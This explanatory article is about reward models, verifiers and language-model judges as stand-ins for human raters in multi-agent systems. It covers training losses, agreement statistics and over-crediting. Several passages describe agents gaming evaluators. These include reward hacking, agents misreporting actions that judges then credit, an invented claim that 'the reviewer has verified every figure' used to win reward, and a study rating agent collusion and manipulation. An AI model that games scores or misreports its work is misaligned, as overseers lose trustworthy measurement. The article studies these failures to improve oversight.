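# Learned evaluators and reward models as proxies for human judgement in multi-agent language model systems

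## Why teams of language models need a stand-in for human judgement

A multi-agent system is a group of language model instances that exchange messages or files to complete one task. Companies use such systems for research, programming and data analysis, often because the work can be done in parallel or because there is too much material for one model to hold at once. Improving a system requires measuring how good its work is. People can judge only a handful of results, so for the rest developers rely on an evaluator, a model that scores the quality of an agent's output, action or message. This is a proxy score because developers use it in place of the human judgement it should predict.

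A team of three agents might write a report on a city's rents. A planner divides the report into five parts, a coder writes the scripts and the text, and a reviewer checks them. The planner sends one overall plan and five assignments. Each part then takes four messages, as the coder submits a draft, the reviewer objects, the coder corrects the draft and the reviewer approves it. With the finished report, the total is 27 messages. At two minutes a message, a person would need 54 minutes to rate them all. Training on a thousand tasks, with eight attempts at each, would produce 216,000 messages. Rating those would take 7,200 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work.

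The team is invented, but real ones produce about as much for a person to read. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted the turns taken per task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns, teams of peers 26.1, and an agent working alone 7.2. An orchestrator is the agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, like the planner here. Only some turns send a message to another agent, but a person checking the work would have to read them all. The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. On the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, six agents take nearly three times as many turns as three.

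Large teams of agents can produce more text than people can realistically read. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reported in February 2026 that 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude had spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. They generated 140 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is very roughly 100 million words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need over three working years to read them once. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and points out that OpenAI set about 10,000 on a single problem. Davenport would outlaw large swarms. Developers who run them anyway have to get most of their scores from something other than people.

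More raters would not entirely solve the problem either, because raters disagree. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists disagreement, cost and slowness as limits on human rating, and finds all three most pressing when scoring has to run continuously during training.

### What a score can stand for

Suppose an evaluator gives the rent report 0.8. The score could mean that readers would like the report (human preference), that its figures are right (correctness), or that the scripts ran and produced the file the client asked for (task success). A report can easily meet one of these targets and miss another. For example, it can state the right median rent but bury it on page nine, or the coder's script can run without an error but average the wrong column.

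Carlini's compiler is a case of task success. The agents worked against test suites, and the finished program passed 99% of the tests in most of them. No human raters produced that score. The tests measured what the compiler did, but an expert reader also cares how the code is written. Carlini judged the code's quality to be reasonable but nowhere near what an expert programmer might produce.

*MASPRM* (2025), a model that scores a team's unfinished discussion, aims instead at correctness, on tasks where somebody can check the final answer. *MASPRM* leaves open-ended writing to future work because such writing has no correct final answer to train on. In the rent report, an answer key can settle the median rent but not whether the introduction is clear.

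### Four ways to make an evaluator

The oldest method in common use starts from human comparisons. Raters see two drafts written for the same request and pick the better one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is often easier and more reliable than giving a draft a number. Developers then build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single score, and training adjusts the weights until the scores predict the raters' choices.

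The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If drafts A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and the training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

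Suppose the model scores draft A at 1.2 and draft B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way more than twice as hard. Over many thousands of comparisons, these small corrections fit the model's scores to what raters generally like. Rankings produce more comparisons from the same amount of raters' time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each request for InstructGPT in 2022; nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

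The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Both drafts in a training pair answer the same request, so nothing in the loss ties the scores for one request to the scores for another. If a team's planner gets 1.2 for a plan and its coder gets 0.4 for a script, the scores do not show that the planner did better, because the two were answering different requests. Giving each draft a single score also forces a consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even when real raters prefer C to A. A single score also combines several qualities into one number. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, object that one score cannot easily express a trade-off between accuracy, helpfulness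 and safety, and does little to explain why a text earned it.

A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. To train one, developers collect answers, label each right or wrong against an answer key, and have the model output a probability *p* that the answer is right. The loss is −log *p* for a right answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct median rent, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.9 to a wrong one, the loss is 2.30. This method doesn't need pairs of answers, and it may not need raters. Developers can also feed right and wrong answers to a Bradley–Terry model as "chosen" and "rejected" drafts. Lambert still classes the result as an ordinary reward model because the loss is the same, but its score now stands for correctness. The meaning of a score therefore depends on where the labels came from, which readers can't tell from the name of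 the method.

A large language model can also do the labelling. It compares, say, 50,000 pairs of drafts, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce its choices, often with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The small model needs so little compute that it can score every message a team sends. But it approximates the large model, which itself only approximates human judgement. If the large model tends to choose long reports, the small one will learn to do the same, and a test of how closely the two agree would count that as success.

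The last method involves no training. Developers give a general language model a text and a rubric, meaning written criteria, and this language model judge returns a score, a preference or a critique. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a judge used to evaluate a system in which a lead agent sends several others to search the web. The judge's rubric covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The engineers tried separate judges for separate criteria, but found that a single prompt returning a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgement. They gave no figures for that agreement. People who tested the system by hand noticed that early agents kept choosing pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, a problem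 the automatic evaluation had missed.

A prompted judge is quick to set up and easy to change, and anyone can read its critique. But Lambert reported in November 2026 that prompted judges still tend to score below trained reward models on benchmarks that test how well evaluators pick the better answer. A judge that sees only the supplied text also cannot tell whether the coder's script runs. A survey by You and colleagues covers a newer design in which the judge is an agent that can open files, run code or look up a source before deciding. They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

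### Scoring one draft or two, the result or the steps

Scoring can be pointwise, where the judge grades one output at a time, or pairwise, where it chooses between two. Eight versions of the rent report need eight pointwise scores, but comparing every version with every other takes 28 pairwise judgements. Pairwise judgements can also be influenced by the order in which the outputs are presented. A widely used judging prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests its designers were concerned that these could bias the judge. A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on pairs but scores drafts individually.

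The evaluator can score the finished report or the steps on the way to it. An outcome reward, which is a single score for the result, is simple and cheap, but it gives full marks to a coding agent that makes two errors that cancel out. A process reward scores each intermediate action or message. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) says process rewards give finer guidance but are more expensive, more complex to design and still vulnerable to reward hacking, where a system raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. Labels are a large part of the cost, and Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, calls human rating of every intermediate step impractical at scale.

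Writers disagree somewhat about what a step's score should mean. In Lambert's account, the label records whether the step itself is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the work so far leads to a correct final answer. In a team, the same step can score well under one definition and badly under the other. If the coder correctly computes the mean when the client asked for the median, the step is correct but brings the report no closer to being right. If the coder mistypes a filter and the reviewer nearly always catches such slips, the step is wrong but the report will probably still be fine.

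How to combine the step scores matters too. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds them up, with an optional discount for earlier steps:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{K-k}\, r_k$$

Without a discount (γ = 1), a team could raise its total score by sending more messages. For example, six messages at 0.5 total 3.0, while three at 0.9 total only 2.7. Using the average or the lowest step score, which Lambert lists as options, removes that particular incentive.

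### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of an evaluator is to choose among the team's outputs, which requires no change to the agents. For example, the team writes eight reports, the evaluator scores them, and the client receives the one with the highest score.

A score can also prompt a revision. The reviewer sends its verdict back to the coder, which tries again until the score is high enough. Carlini's agents worked this way, using failing tests to find what to fix, and Carlini warned that the agents will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect. Commercial tools now include the same arrangement. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation, for example, describes named agents that split a task and share a message board, with a verifier that checks their work.

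The most far-reaching use is reinforcement learning, which changes the agent's weights. The agent being trained is called the policy. A policy maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next, so a coder asked twice for the same chart may write two different scripts. Reinforcement learning has the policy produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. If eight reports average 0.5, a report that scores 0.8 gets a push of +0.3 and one that scores 0.3 gets a push of −0.2. When the whole report gets a single score, the push applies to all 27 messages behind it, including any bad ones, and dividing the credit properly among them is a separate problem.

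Training that chases the score alone can pull a model a long way from the sensible text that it wrote at the start. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

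In practice, the training program estimates the divergence from the model's outputs. For each text, it takes the log of the probability the new model gives that text and subtracts the log of the probability the old model gives it. If the trained coder is 20 times as likely as the old one to write a certain report, the difference is log 20, or about 3.0. With λ at 0.1, that report loses 0.3 from its score. A larger λ keeps the coder closer to the old model, and a smaller one lets it change more to raise its score. The penalty limits this change but doesn't correct errors in the evaluator's scoring.

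### From human raters to evaluators of teams

Reward models are older than language model agents. In Lambert's history, an early system called TAMER had people score an agent's actions and fitted a reward model to their scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between stretches of play. Between 2019 and 2022 researchers applied the method to language models. They began with tasks such as summarising, then used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

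Human comparisons remained expensive, and from 2023 researchers increasingly prompted strong language models to act as judges. Developers soon used the judges' verdicts as training data in place of human choices, a practice known as AI feedback. These judges mostly graded single answers. Yu describes a shift that began in 2024 towards evaluators that follow an agent's whole chain of actions, because a pass or fail at the end reveals little about where the work went wrong. By late 2025, *MASPRM* had extended step-by-step scoring to discussions among several agents. As evaluators covered more of the work at each stage, people directly rated a smaller share of it.

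Any proxy can fail once someone optimises it, even one that is right on average. An evaluator's score is part quality and part error, so a search for high scores finds both good reports and reports that the evaluator overrates. The error seldom matters much when choosing between two drafts. An overrated draft is more likely to score highest when there are thousands to choose from, or when training repeatedly reinforces whatever scored well, and past some point real quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right goal. If the raters behind a reward model favoured confident summaries, the coder can score higher by writing confidently about a wrong median rent, and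 each round of training will make it do so more often.

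## Checking an evaluator against human ratings

Developers can test an evaluator's scores before relying on them by having people rate a sample of the same outputs and comparing the two sets of ratings. The comparison is only as good as the human ratings, so developers put much of their care into collecting them.

### Collecting the human ratings

The sample has to include bad work as well as good. If nearly all of a team's reports are fine, a random hundred might contain only five poor ones, too few to show whether a judge can spot them. In *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reads the messages agents send each other and rates from 0 to 5 how far some of the agents seem to be colluding. The researchers used these scores to pick 36 transcripts for the human check, a third each with low, middling and high scores. This guarantees variety,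 but it may also make the judge look better than it would on a typical batch, because a mixed batch is easier to rank.

Raters should work blind. Someone who knows that the company's new system wrote a report may look for reasons to like it, and someone who can see that the evaluator gave it 4 out of 5 will tend to give a score closer to 4. If raters compare two outputs side by side, the order should be random.

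Each item also needs more than one rating, because a single rating can't separate the judge's mistakes from one person's unusual opinion. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 recordings of agents operating Android phones. Between two and four people independently labelled each run a success or a failure, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They settled disagreements by discussion. This gives a cleaner label but hides which cases were close, so the original ratings are worth keeping too.

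The agreement between people is called the human ceiling, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. A judge can exceed this ceiling when it is compared with a label that several people reached together, because that label contains less noise than one person's verdict and the judge can match it more often than a single rater would. The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested matched the settled labels in 90.9% of runs.

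### Five measures of agreement

Suppose a judge and a human rater each pass or fail the same 100 transcripts.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, here (65 + 15)/100, or 80%. That is only 10 percentage points higher than the 70% that a judge would get on these transcripts by passing everything without reading it.

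Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. The judge passes 80% and the human 70%, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and both fail 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which makes $p_e$ 0.62. Kappa is then 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

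Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If almost every transcript deserves a pass, chance agreement is very high, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa also doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails. If the judge had wrongly failed 15 transcripts and wrongly passed 5, kappa would still be 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and copes with missing ratings:

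$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all their ratings were shuffled. On a graded scale, alpha can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For the 100 transcripts, alpha is also 0.47. Because alpha pools all the raters, a low value doesn't show whether everyone disagrees or one person disagrees with the rest. A high value shows only that the raters are consistent, and they could all be making the same mistake.

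Rank correlation measures whether judge and human put outputs in the same order. Spearman's rho correlates the positions in the two rankings. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of outputs and asks whether the two raters order it the same way. The version called tau-b allows for ties, which are common on a scale from 0 to 5:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

$C$ counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order, $D$ the pairs they put in opposite order and $N$ all pairs, while $T_1$ and $T_2$ count the pairs that each rater ties. All these correlations run from −1 to 1, and none measures whether one rater scores higher overall than the other. If a judge gives every report two points more than people do, the rank correlation is 1, yet a pass mark of 4 would pass reports that people scored 2.

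The mean score difference, the average of the judge's score minus the human's, detects this. But errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that scores half the reports two points too high and the other half two points too low has a mean difference of zero. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge in the table scores only 0.10 higher than the human on average, although the two disagree on 20 transcripts.

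### Over-crediting

The judge passed 15 of the 30 transcripts that the human failed (top of the "Human fails" column). This is over-crediting, which means passing work that human raters or ground truth would fail, and it is the most worrying result in the table for anyone planning to train on the scores. The judge made the opposite error much less often, failing only 5 of the 70 transcripts that the human passed.

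Over-crediting can be measured as the share of bad work that passes (15 of 30, or 50%) or as the share of passes that are bad (15 of 80, or 19%). Researchers usually report the complement of the second figure, called precision, which is the share of passes that were deserved (81% here). Precision changes with the quality of the work even when the judge doesn't change. If the team got worse and the human passed only 30 transcripts in 100, a judge that still passed good and bad work at the same rates would pass about 63, of which 35 would be bad. Its precision would fall to 44%. The share of bad work that passes is estimated only from the transcripts the human failed. With just 30 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

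*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model judges on 1,302 runs by single agents working on websites, each of which experts had labelled a success or failure. The judges over-credited the agents. None reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures according to the experts. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL had a success rate of 33.3% according to the experts and 52.6% according to a judge built on GPT-4o. For an agent built on GPT-4o, the rates were 42.3% and 50.0%. The judge reversed the experts' ranking of the two agents because it overestimated the Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate by 19.3 percentage points and the GPT-4o agent's by only 7.7.

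Hand-written rules had the opposite fault, passing only 55.9% of the runs that experts called successful. One rule, for instance, required the answer to be only the name of a national park, so it failed an agent that gave the right name in a full sentence.

The judges often made mistakes by accepting the agent's account. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge credited a purchase. A team's transcript will probably contain many more such claims, since agents constantly report their actions to each other.

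The judges in that study ran on models that companies have since replaced. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on their phone recordings and found accuracies between 76% and 91%. Four of their five models were newer, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL, was also a judge in the earlier study. The tasks were different, so the results don't measure progress directly. The kind of error depended on the model behind the judge. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 runs that at least four out of five judging methods got wrong, and 71 of these were failures judged as successes. The methods missed conditions, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one, or accepted half-finished work. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes judged as failures, often because the methods gave too much weight to the last screenshot and missed what the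 agent had done earlier.

Developers can reduce over-crediting by requiring more votes, but they will miss more true successes. With GPT-5-mini, passing a run when at least three of six methods approved it gave 90.0% precision and found 93.3% of the true successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but reduced the share of true successes found to 67.4%.

### A judge among its human raters

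Nakamura and colleagues tested their judge with three rubrics. The Simple rubric covers whether the agents colluded, the Medium rubric covers whether they tried to tamper with other agents' decisions elsewhere, and the Complex rubric covers whether they tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate agents on other message boards. Three people each rated all 36 transcripts on every rubric, giving 324 ratings. The score is meant to represent how a person would read the conversation, not whether the agents then acted on it.

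| Rubric | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge against median human (tau-b) | Judge against two people (tau-b) | Third person against the same two (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.756 | 0.669 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Medium | 0.639 | 0.371 | 0.424 | 0.662 |
| Complex | 0.513 | 0.416 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

The middle column compares the judge with the median of the three human ratings. If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.669 would mean that the judge and the human median put about 83% of transcript pairs in the same order, and 0.371 would mean 69%. Guessing would get 50%. The judge agreed with the human ratings fairly well on the Simple rubric and much less on the others.

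Those figures alone don't show whether the judge is poor or the question is hard. People also agreed less about the Complex rubric. The last two columns report a leave-one-human-out test that helps distinguish these possibilities. The researchers set one rater aside, used the consensus of the other two as the reference, and measured how well the judge and the held-out rater each matched it. They repeated this for each rater and averaged the results. On the Complex rubric, the judge did slightly better than the held-out rater, so its modest score there probably has more to do with the question than with the judge.

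On the Medium rubric, the judge reached 0.424 and the held-out person 0.662. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual rater did, because the confidence interval for the difference included zero on every rubric. This overstates the evidence for the judge on the Medium rubric. With only 36 transcripts, the intervals will be wide, and an interval that includes zero can also include a serious shortfall. The other two rubrics support the conclusion better. All the judge's figures measure how it orders conversations, so they don't show whether it scores them higher or lower than people do. The main experiments also average the three rubrics into one score, while the human check covers each rubric separately.

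### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

Agreement among several judges may not be a reliable substitute for human ratings. Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*. They used a team of agents to write murder mystery scripts, then trained a model on the scripts to play the game. Much of the play has no correct answer, so language model judges score how convincingly the model stays in character and how well it explains the crime. On 100 examples of each task, three judges from different companies agreed with a kappa of 0.58 for the explanations and 0.47 for the role-play.

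Even perfect agreement among the judges would not have shown that they agreed with people. Three judges could all give exactly the verdicts in the table of 100 transcripts. Their kappa with each other would be 1, and each would still pass half of the bad work. Averaging their verdicts would change nothing, because averaging only removes errors that differ from judge to judge. Language models learn from similar text and can easily share a bias toward long or confident answers. In the phone recordings, most methods gave the wrong verdict on 22 runs with both Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-5-mini, and in 17 of these they passed a run that had failed. Wang and colleagues think these runs are ambiguous, but a developer who had only compared the judges with each other would have regarded them as settled. Disagreement between judges is more informative, because when one passes an output and another fails it,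 one of them must disagree with the human.

Zhong and colleagues separately compared the judges' scores with human ratings. The average of the three judges had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.71 for the explanations and 0.62 for role-play. In 14% of the role-play examples, the human and average judge scores differed by three or more points on a ten-point scale. With DeepSeek-R1 as the only judge, the figure was 18%. The published differences run from −1 to more than 4, which suggests that either the humans or the judges scored consistently higher, and a rank correlation would not show this. The judges clearly track human opinion, but loosely enough that many individual rewards will be inaccurate. The analysis does not compare the human raters with each other, so we cannot tell how close 0.62 is to the level of agreement between people.

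Judges can also agree with each other while measuring the wrong quality. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) had judges score how much users would trust an agent that acts without being asked. The scores mostly reflected how well the agent did the task. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after the agent once took more or less initiative than they wanted, even though the result was correct.

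### People's preferences and what they leave out

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) reports one of the clearer comparisons of judges with people on a multi-agent system. The system answers questions about health check-ups, either by sending a question to one specialised agent or by splitting it among several and merging their answers. For each of 120 questions, two evaluators chose between the multi-agent answer and another answer, shown in random order and without labels. They preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7% and 68.3% of cases, and agreed on 110 questions (kappa 0.810).

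Four language model judges scored the same answers. Their kappas with the two human evaluators ranged from 0.363 for Solar-Pro-4 to 0.778 for Claude Opus 5.5, all below the human ceiling, although the best came close. The judges did better on the overall result, preferring the multi-agent answers in 65.0% to 72.2% of cases, within a few points of the human evaluators. A judge can get many individual answers wrong and still give about the right overall percentage, because its errors partly cancel.

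The study also shows why percentage agreement can mislead. Two of the judges gave the same score for medical safety to 89.6% of answers, but their kappa was only 0.472, because nearly all the answers got the same score anyway. (The kappas between judges seem to be a weighted kind that gives partial credit for near misses. Ordinary kappa can never exceed percentage agreement, and one of these does.)

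The human evaluators were quality assurance staff at the company that built the system, and had no clinical training. Their agreement shows that two careful lay readers liked the same answers, but not that the advice was medically sound, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that it does. The main judge found at least one critical failure in similar shares of the single-agent answers (15.0%) and the multi-agent answers (13.3%). Length may also explain part of the preference, as the multi-agent answers were about a third longer. Among the 22 pairs of similar length, the two evaluators chose the multi-agent answer 59.1% and 50.0% of the time, though that is too few pairs to establish whether length mattered. Human ratings are also only a proxy for quality, and if people and judges both favour longer answers, their shared bias will appear as agreement in a validation study.

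### Whether accuracy predicts value in training

A reward model can match human ratings on a test set and still give poor results when used for training. Testing this directly means training a language model with it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and asking people to judge the result, which is expensive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for cheaper measures that predict the outcome. Its benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, contains 16,038 human choices between two answers and 81,760 answers to questions with checkable solutions.

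The researchers then tested nine reward models by using their choices to train a language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests, and each reward model chose among them. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of choices using direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine trained copies scored no higher than the original model.

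Accuracy on individual pairs of answers predicted these results best. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value. On hard requests, for example, the ranking of 20 language models by Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the nine reward models, had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it picked the answer people preferred only 57% of the time. A crude baseline that favours the longer answer was right 60% of the time. The language model trained on the Skywork model's choices scored 1173 on the Arena, compared with 1178 before that training. As with the health check-up judges, individual errors cancel when averaged over many answers, but training uses each choice separately, so the errors affect the trained model.

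A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories correlated more strongly with the Arena result than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Only nine reward models were tested, and all were used to train the same small model, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. The finding about pairs and rankings is more robust because there is a clear reason for it.

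RewardBench 2, from 2025, covers chat, reasoning and safety, like the original RewardBench. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, object that such benchmarks test only general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Each of their own pairs contains two good answers, only one of which suits the particular user, and the best evaluator picked that one 75.94% of the time. They also checked whether accuracy on these pairs predicted how useful six reward models were in practice. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for choosing the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Older personalised test sets reached at most 0.14, but Ma and colleagues go too far in calling their benchmark a faithful predictor, because with only six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They reply that each model's accuracy rests on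 about a thousand pairs per subject area, but this makes the accuracies precise without increasing the number of models.

For agents, the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a phone-operating agent with four sources of reward. The accuracy column shows how often each source matched the human labels, and the last column shows how many of the easier tasks the agent could do at its best point in training.

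| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate evaluators produced better agents. The rules had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers also used them to measure success at the end. The last two rows are the most relevant to over-crediting. Both judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 wrongly passed far fewer runs, and the agent trained with it did a little better. This fits the idea that rewarding bad work does more harm than withholding reward from good work. The evidence is thin, however, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

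When the same researchers used judges only to rank agents, precision had a correlation of 0.00 with getting the ranking right, compared with 0.89 for overall accuracy. A judge that over-credits every agent equally still puts them in the right order. The right measure therefore depends on how the judge will be used, and one that ranks agents well may still provide a poor reward for training. Both training experiments used single models, so it is still unclear whether these findings apply to teams.

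### Why a fixed test set cannot certify an evaluator

The accuracy of an evaluator is always its accuracy on somebody's outputs. If $a(y)$ is the probability that it judges output $y$ correctly, its accuracy on a policy $\pi$ is

$$A(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, a(y)$$

A test set estimates the evaluator's accuracy on test outputs and others from the models that wrote them. Training then changes the policy $\pi$, and overoptimisation moves it towards outputs that the evaluator scores too highly, so a fixed evaluator can become much less accurate.

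The team in the earlier example, which writes reports on rents, might state in one report out of a hundred that the reviewer has verified every figure. If the judge passes all of these reports but four out of five contain serious errors, it is right about only 20% of them. If it is right about roughly 90% of the other reports, its accuracy on the untrained team's work is 89%. A sample of 100 reports would contain perhaps one with this statement, while training on 8,000 reports would reward about 80 of them. Once the statement appears in 60% of reports, the judge's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%, or 48%.

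A larger test set helps only with errors that the untrained team already makes reasonably often. If the sentence appeared in one report in a thousand, a sample the size of the one in *COLOSSEUM* would miss it 96% of the time. Some exploits may not occur until training has changed the team's behaviour, so no one can rate them in advance.

The training experiments don't fill this gap either. Frick and colleagues trained only on answers from the original model, so their reward models never scored the new behaviour of a model in training. Wang and colleagues did score new behaviour, but their accuracy figures come from runs by four other agents. They also tested a judge that other researchers had trained on web tasks, and on phone recordings it was the least accurate judge in their study. To find out how well an evaluator works on a trained team, people have to rate the team's current output,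 and rate it again as training changes the team.

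## Using scores to choose answers and assign work

A developer can use an evaluator to improve a team's results without changing any model's weights. Its scores determine which of several outputs the client receives, which ideas the agents develop further, or which plan they carry out.

### Keeping the best of n

In best-of-n selection, a model or a team produces n outputs for the same request, an evaluator scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring output. A team's output can be the result of a whole run or one part of the run, such as the coder's script.

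The method is most attractive when the system produces good outputs fairly often but not reliably. Suppose the team that writes reports on rents gets the median rent right in 60% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%. An evaluator that always recognised the right figure would raise the team's accuracy from 60% to almost 100%.

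Real evaluators make mistakes, and extra runs may not make up for them. Suppose 60 of every 100 reports are correct, a verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and the program picks at random among those that pass. Then 54 correct reports and 20 wrong ones pass, so the client gets a correct one 73% of the time. Running the team 800 times instead of eight would not change this. Picking the report with the highest graded score can do better if top scores are more reliable than a pass, but searching through very many outputs also finds more that the evaluator overrates.

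Some tasks don't need an evaluator, because self-consistency can pick the answer that appears most often among the outputs. This works for a median rent, but not for the introduction to a report, because eight drafts will all be different. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong.

### Several verifiers, one aspect each

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, kept best-of-n selection but replaced the single evaluator with a group of them. Each aspect verifier is an ordinary language model with a prompt to check one aspect of an output, such as its logic or its arithmetic, and answer True or False. An output's score is the share of the m verifiers that approve it:

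$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j(o), \qquad v_j(o) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The researchers chose votes because votes are easy to add up. Scores from different reward models are harder to add because each model has its own scale.

Votes help most when the verifiers make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of reports are right, and each of five verifiers passes 90% of the right reports and 50% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all five will pass 59% of the right reports but only 3% of the wrong ones. A report that all five pass will then be right 97% of the time, compared with 73% for a report passed by one verifier. If the five always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be 73%.

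Lifshitz and colleagues varied the model, the aspect being checked and the method of checking so that the verifiers would make different mistakes. Some verifiers answer immediately, while others go through the solution step by step, restate it or try edge cases. They wrote 20 verifiers, using Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and for each subject kept the subset that worked best on a separate set of questions. The verifiers don't see each other's verdicts.

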